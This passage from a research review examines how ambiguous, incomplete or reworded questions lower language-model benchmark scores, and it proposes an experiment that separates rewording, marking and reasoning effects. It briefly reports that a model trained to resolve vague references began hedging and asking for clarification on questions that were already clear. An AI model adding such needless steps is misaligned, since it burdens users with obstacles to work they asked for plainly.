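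Reasoning helped every model here, whereas reasoning training was found to make abstention worse. The two findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. A model choosing between two cases has to judge which one is settled, but it never has to decide whether to withhold an answer. More reasoning may improve that judgement even if training makes models more likely to answer when they should abstain. The models here are also newer. The cases are short and artificial, and only one doctor checked their wording.

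### What this means for tests that keep the original answer

When a test deletes facts from its questions but still scores responses against the original answers, some questions can still be answered, like the one about the 80-year-old patient, and others can't. Models can often match the original answer even when facts are missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion parameters correctly answered 60% to 70% of MediQ cases from the incomplete opening information alone. A high score after deletion is therefore poor evidence that a model handled the missing facts well.

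Scoring every question against its original gold answer can rank a less careful model above a more careful one. Suppose a test deletes a necessary fact from 50 of 100 questions and an unnecessary fact from the rest. A careful model gets 45 of the solvable questions right and abstains on all the unsolvable ones, so it scores 45. A less careful model gets 40 of the solvable questions right and guesses on the unsolvable ones, matching the gold answer 15 times, so it scores 55.

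| | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable questions answered correctly | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unsolvable questions matching the gold answer | 0 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Score against the original answers | 45% | 55% |
| Score with credit for abstaining correctly | 95% | 40% |

This is plausible, given how differently the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment behaved. Reasoning training could raise a model's score on such a test just by making it abstain less. The incomplete programming descriptions have the same weakness, because a model gets no credit from a program's tests for asking about the missing detail.

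A fairer test would first identify which questions still have an answer, then report results separately for those that do and those that don't. A short program can identify them for checklists and equations. For a diagnosis or a vaguely worded factual question, people who know the subject have to decide, and they may disagree.

Marking answers to unsolvable questions also requires more than two categories. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five types of response: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption openly, declining to answer, giving an answer that depends on the missing fact, and asking for it. It ranks the last two above a plain refusal. In James's case, a model could say that he runs nine times the length of one sprint each week. That answer is correct and more useful than "I don't know", but it would score zero if marked against a gold answer of 540.

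## Which tasks and models lose most, and how far the causes can be separated

The table below lists the main experiments described so far. Its first row comes from *Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DisambiguSLM.

| Task and source | What the researchers changed | Could a reader still find the gold answer? | Who checked | Models and date | Fall |
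|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, fact-checking and science (DisambiguSLM team) | Made references vague, dropped minor context | Probably for most, but unknown | Nobody, as far as the paper reports | GPT-4o-mini, April 2026 | 2.4 to 5.6 points |
| Short programs (Larbi and colleagues) | Made descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory | Sometimes | Five researchers, who looked for the flaw and not for solvability | GPT-4 and six open models, July 2025 | 11.6 to 77.5 points |
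| Software issues (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig) | Left out one or more kinds of information | Sometimes, from the existing code | The researchers, for 50 versions | Seed OSS 36B, 2026 | 20.1 points |
| Factual questions (Huang and colleagues) | Clarified unclear questions with the gold answer in view | Often not from the original wording | The researchers, to a limited extent | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, February 2026 | F1 changed by −1.6 to +20.3 points |
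| School arithmetic (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Added a remark | Disputed | Nobody outside Apple | Models from 2024, October 2024 | 15.3 points for o1-preview, 62.7 for Phi-3-mini |
| School arithmetic, repeated with audited remarks | Added a remark | Yes, in GPT-5.5's judgement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, March 2026 | 0 to 2 points |
| Six tasks in conversation (Laban and colleagues) | Spread the instruction over several messages | Yes, by the last message | Two researchers, after an automatic filter | 15 models, May 2025 | 7.9 to 52.0 points, by task |
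| School arithmetic (Fan and colleagues) | Removed a necessary number | No | People, who discarded solvable problems | Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 | Not measured; models abstained on 16.5% to 55.7% |
| Diagnosis (Wong and colleagues) | Hid one category of information | Unknown | Nobody | Llama 3.3 70B, 2026 | 19.8 points without laboratory tests |
| Medical checklists (Watanabe and colleagues) | Removed facts but left the answer settled | Yes | The checklists' own rules | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 | 0 to 15 points |

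### Which comparisons are fair

We can't tell from the sizes of these falls which tasks are most affected by unclear wording. The largest, 77.5 points, came from contradictory programming descriptions, where a program could often pass only by ignoring part of the description. The falls were small for the audited remarks and the checklists, but there the answer could still be worked out and most of the models were newer.

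The conversation experiment gives the fairest comparison between tasks, because the researchers split every task by the same method and 13 of the 15 models did all six. The other two models did all but the summaries. Scores fell by 59% on database queries and 30% on Python functions. The number of pieces probably doesn't explain much of that difference. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces.

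Larbi and colleagues compare two programming benchmarks and suggest that ambiguity hurts more on HumanEval because its tasks need deeper reasoning, while missing details hurt more on MBPP. But on MBPP the effects of the ambiguous and incomplete rewrites differed by only about one point. Nobody measured how much each rewrite changed its description, so GPT-4, which wrote them, may have made the HumanEval ones vaguer.

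Comparisons by model size are no clearer. In the conversations, Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its original score and the far stronger GPT-4.1 kept 61.8%. Laban and colleagues think this is partly because weaker models start lower and have less to lose. That could explain similar losses in points, but not in percentages, since any model can lose 100% of its score. Size seemed to matter more when the models received all the pieces in one message. The three weakest models kept 86% to 92% of their scores, while several of the strongest lost nothing. But Llama 4 Scout, which is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, kept only 91%.

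Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires two versions of the same model, one with the training and one without. Kirichenko and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues had such pairs but mainly measured abstention. No experiment in the table shows whether the training makes models better or worse at vague questions that still have an answer. The reasoning models in the conversation experiment lost about as much as the others, but they also differ from them in many ways besides reasoning training. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues think longer replies contain more unfounded assumptions.

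### Rewording alone

Rewriting a question to change its clarity also changes its words. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from the humanities to the sciences. The rewording was meant to preserve each question's meaning. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a program analysed each sentence's grammar and chose a suitable change, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, which Llama then made. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 points with changed syntax.

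Some of the synonyms changed more than the style. One question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and its answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his best-known theory. The rewrite changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes "Expectancy-value", the name of a different theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". The researchers had told Llama to keep technical terms but don't report having people check that it did. A psychology student might also do worse on the new version, so the 7.72-point drop is probably larger than harmless rewording alone would cause.

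The comparison is cleaner on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer appears in a passage, because the researchers told Llama not to change the answer's wording. F1 fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with changed syntax. The syntax changes also altered less text, since they applied only to main clauses with the right structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on understanding grammar, but the large gap supporting this comes mostly from MMLU.

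They also found that bigger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the size of the model and the size of the fall. On SQuAD and on a set of clinical cases, bigger models lost less. Part of the MMLU result comes from models that had almost nothing to lose. Guessing among four options scores 25%, and Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%. If a model scores $s$ on the original questions and loses $d$ points, the share of its above-chance score that it loses is

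$$\frac{d}{s-25}.$$

| Model | Original score | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, the larger Llama and Qwen models did better than the smaller ones, and size made no difference for Gemma. So larger models aren't reliably better, but the evidence that size does harm is also weak.

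GPT-4o-mini lost 2.4 to 5.6 points on the DisambiguSLM rewrites, less than the average loss on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms. Rewording alone could therefore explain these losses, although the questions and models differ. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their programming tasks. Models may have seen the original descriptions in training, and any rewrite removes the advantage of having memorized them.

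### References that common sense can resolve

Some vague references are easy to resolve. If a conversation has mentioned a helicopter and a drum, and the user asks "Why can it fly?", "it" must be the helicopter. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) asked five models 52 questions like this in five languages, with and without a request to answer in simple language.

Reported accuracy ranges from 94% (Llama 3.1 8B in English) down to 21% (Qwen3-32B in Arabic, with the request for simple language). But these figures count only "direct" answers, which name the helicopter and don't mention the drum. An answer that adds that drums can't fly would fail, so the 21% is poor evidence that Qwen misunderstood the question. By a looser measure, which also accepts answers that mention both objects, every model scored at least 90% in every setting. That measure is too lenient, since an answer that explained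 how both objects fly would pass.

The researchers made another 227 questions truly ambiguous by adding a second possible referent, such as an owl. A model got credit for naming both the helicopter and the owl, asking which one the user meant, or making clear that it was assuming one of them. In English, GPT-4o did one of these 81% of the time, but only 18% of the time when the user asked for simple language. Asking for simple language doesn't change what "it" could mean, and GPT-4o had handled the same questions well without that request. The 63-point fall must therefore come from how the model answered, not from an inability to detect the ambiguity.

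Asking GPT-4o to first use common sense to work through the ambiguity also lowered its score, from 81% to 44%. It often ruled out the drum, then settled on just one of the two remaining objects. Ellinger and Groh raised Llama 3.1 8B's score across the five languages from 13% to 96% by training it on 1,388 pairs of better and worse answers. But the trained model also began to hedge and ask for clarification unnecessarily on questions with only one possible referent.

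### Whether models register ambiguity internally

If a model answers an ambiguous question without comment, we can't tell from its answer whether it detected the ambiguity. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside the models. They started with 40 ambiguous sentences, including "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person could have the telescope. Changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, while changing it to "book" removes it. Swaps like these produced 1,529 sentences.

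Four models with about 7 billion parameters did badly when the researchers asked them whether each sentence was ambiguous. On the sentences with ambiguous grammar, average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, and the best of the four, Gemma, answered "yes" to almost everything. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activity. For Llama 3 and Gemma, probes told ambiguous sentences from clear ones with at least 90% accuracy using the activity at the last noun or the final punctuation mark.

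The probes covered only 142 sentences, all variants of the telescope sentence. The last noun usually decides whether a variant is ambiguous, so a probe could score well by separating viewing instruments from other objects, without detecting ambiguity. Probes also scored 60% to 70% at the first noun and verb. These models process text from left to right and hadn't yet reached the last noun, so something else in the data must help the probes. A better test would be to train a probe on the telescope sentences and try it on a different kind of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings.

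Researchers can also look for ambiguity using only a model's answers, by rewording a question several times and checking whether the answers disagree. Usually a language model writes the paraphrases, and *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) identified a flaw in this method. To paraphrase a question, a model has to interpret it, and the new wording may express only the interpretation it chose. Asked to reword "When did the team win the championship?", a model might write "In what year did the team win the league title?" That rules out a cup competition, so the answers may agree more than they should.

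Chen and colleagues reworded questions using small changes that require no understanding of the question. Their program replaces words with dictionary synonyms, expands "who's" to "who is", or adds a short opening phrase. It collects five answers to the original question and one to each variant, then scores how much they disagree. In a test with questions about images, having a language model write the paraphrases instead lowered the average disagreement on ambiguous questions below the level found with no rewording.

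AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On the image questions, language-model paraphrases lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. Across four datasets and three families of small and medium-sized models, the new methods averaged 0.61 to 0.64, which is better than the best alternatives (0.57 to 0.59) but still poor.

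With Gemma 3 27B, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous image questions, and 154 of the missed questions had unclear references. The model often picked the same object every time, so its answers agreed, much like the programming models that wrote the same wrong program ten times. The method also raised 46 false alarms on 180 clear questions. Almost half of these involved counting, where answers can vary because the model counts badly, so disagreement can't distinguish an unclear question from a weak model.

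### The best models on clear questions

Even the best models of late 2026 sometimes answer clear questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark published in November 2026, tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

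Much of that drop follows from the stricter scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries would get four in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had failed, so the results may understate how reliable leading models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

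The benchmark tests consistency on questions meant to have one clear answer, such as one about the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Its results still matter for the paired experiments, because a model that is asked each question once will get some clear questions right and their close variants wrong by chance. When a strong model loses two or three points on a vague rewrite, researchers need to know how often its answers change when the question is just as clear.

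### A design that would separate the causes

A better experiment would give models three versions of each question: the original, a plain paraphrase and an ambiguous rewrite. Let $A_O$, $A_P$ and $A_R$ be a model's accuracy on them, marked against the gold answer, and let $A_R^{*}$ be its accuracy on the ambiguous rewrite when every valid reading earns credit. The total fall is then

$$A_O - A_R = (A_O - A_P) + (A_P - A_R^{*}) + (A_R^{*} - A_R).$$

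The first term is the accuracy lost to new wording, the middle term is the loss that could be evidence of fragile reasoning, and the last is the loss from marking valid answers wrong. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals, 86% on the paraphrases and 70% on the ambiguous rewrites, and that this last score rises to 81% when every valid reading gets credit. Of the 20-point fall, 4 points come from rewording, 11 come from marking, and only 5 might reflect worse reasoning.

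Researchers should have people answer the same rewrites. The answers would show which readings are valid and how common each one is, which would give a rough accuracy ceiling. They would also identify questions that nobody can answer, which researchers could report separately. If people lost the same 5 points as the model, we would have little reason to call the model's reasoning fragile.

The model should also be able to ask a question and get a reply from someone who has seen the original. If its score then returned to 86%, the missing information would explain the loss. If it stayed low even after the right question and a clear reply, poor reasoning would be the better explanation.

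Several experiments had parts of this design, but none had all of it.

| Part of the design | Experiments that had it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| People answer the same unclear questions | Tsvilodub and colleagues; Shore and colleagues | They tested missing facts and unclear pronouns, not rewrites marked against an original gold answer |
| Plain-paraphrase control | Laban and colleagues | The control joined the reworded pieces into a list, but the simulated user reworded them again |
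| Credit for every valid reading | Ellinger and Groh | The test covered only short questions with "it" |
| Option to ask and get a reply | Laban and colleagues; Vijayvargiya and colleagues; Richter and Papadakis; Wong and colleagues | A language model or program played the user, and Richter and Papadakis allowed questions only when draft programs disagreed |

One weakness of this design is that giving credit for every valid reading makes guessing easier. If two of four options are acceptable, a model that guesses will score 50% instead of 25%, which could hide some bad reasoning. Another weakness is that a language model may make a question clearer while paraphrasing it, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest. That would inflate the control score and make ambiguity look more harmful than it is. People could write the paraphrases instead, and others could check that the paraphrases keep technical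 terms such as "hierarchy of needs".

Finding enough qualified people would be difficult for graduate-level science, so school arithmetic and pronoun questions are better places to start. The experiment would also need more questions than the 200 that the DisambiguSLM team rewrote. If a share $b$ of the answers change from right to wrong and a share $c$ change from wrong to right, the standard error of the fall across $n$ questions is

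$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 15\%$ and $c = 10\%$, the fall is 5 points. Its standard error is 3.5 points with 200 questions and 2.5 with 400, so telling a fall of this size from chance would take about 400 questions.
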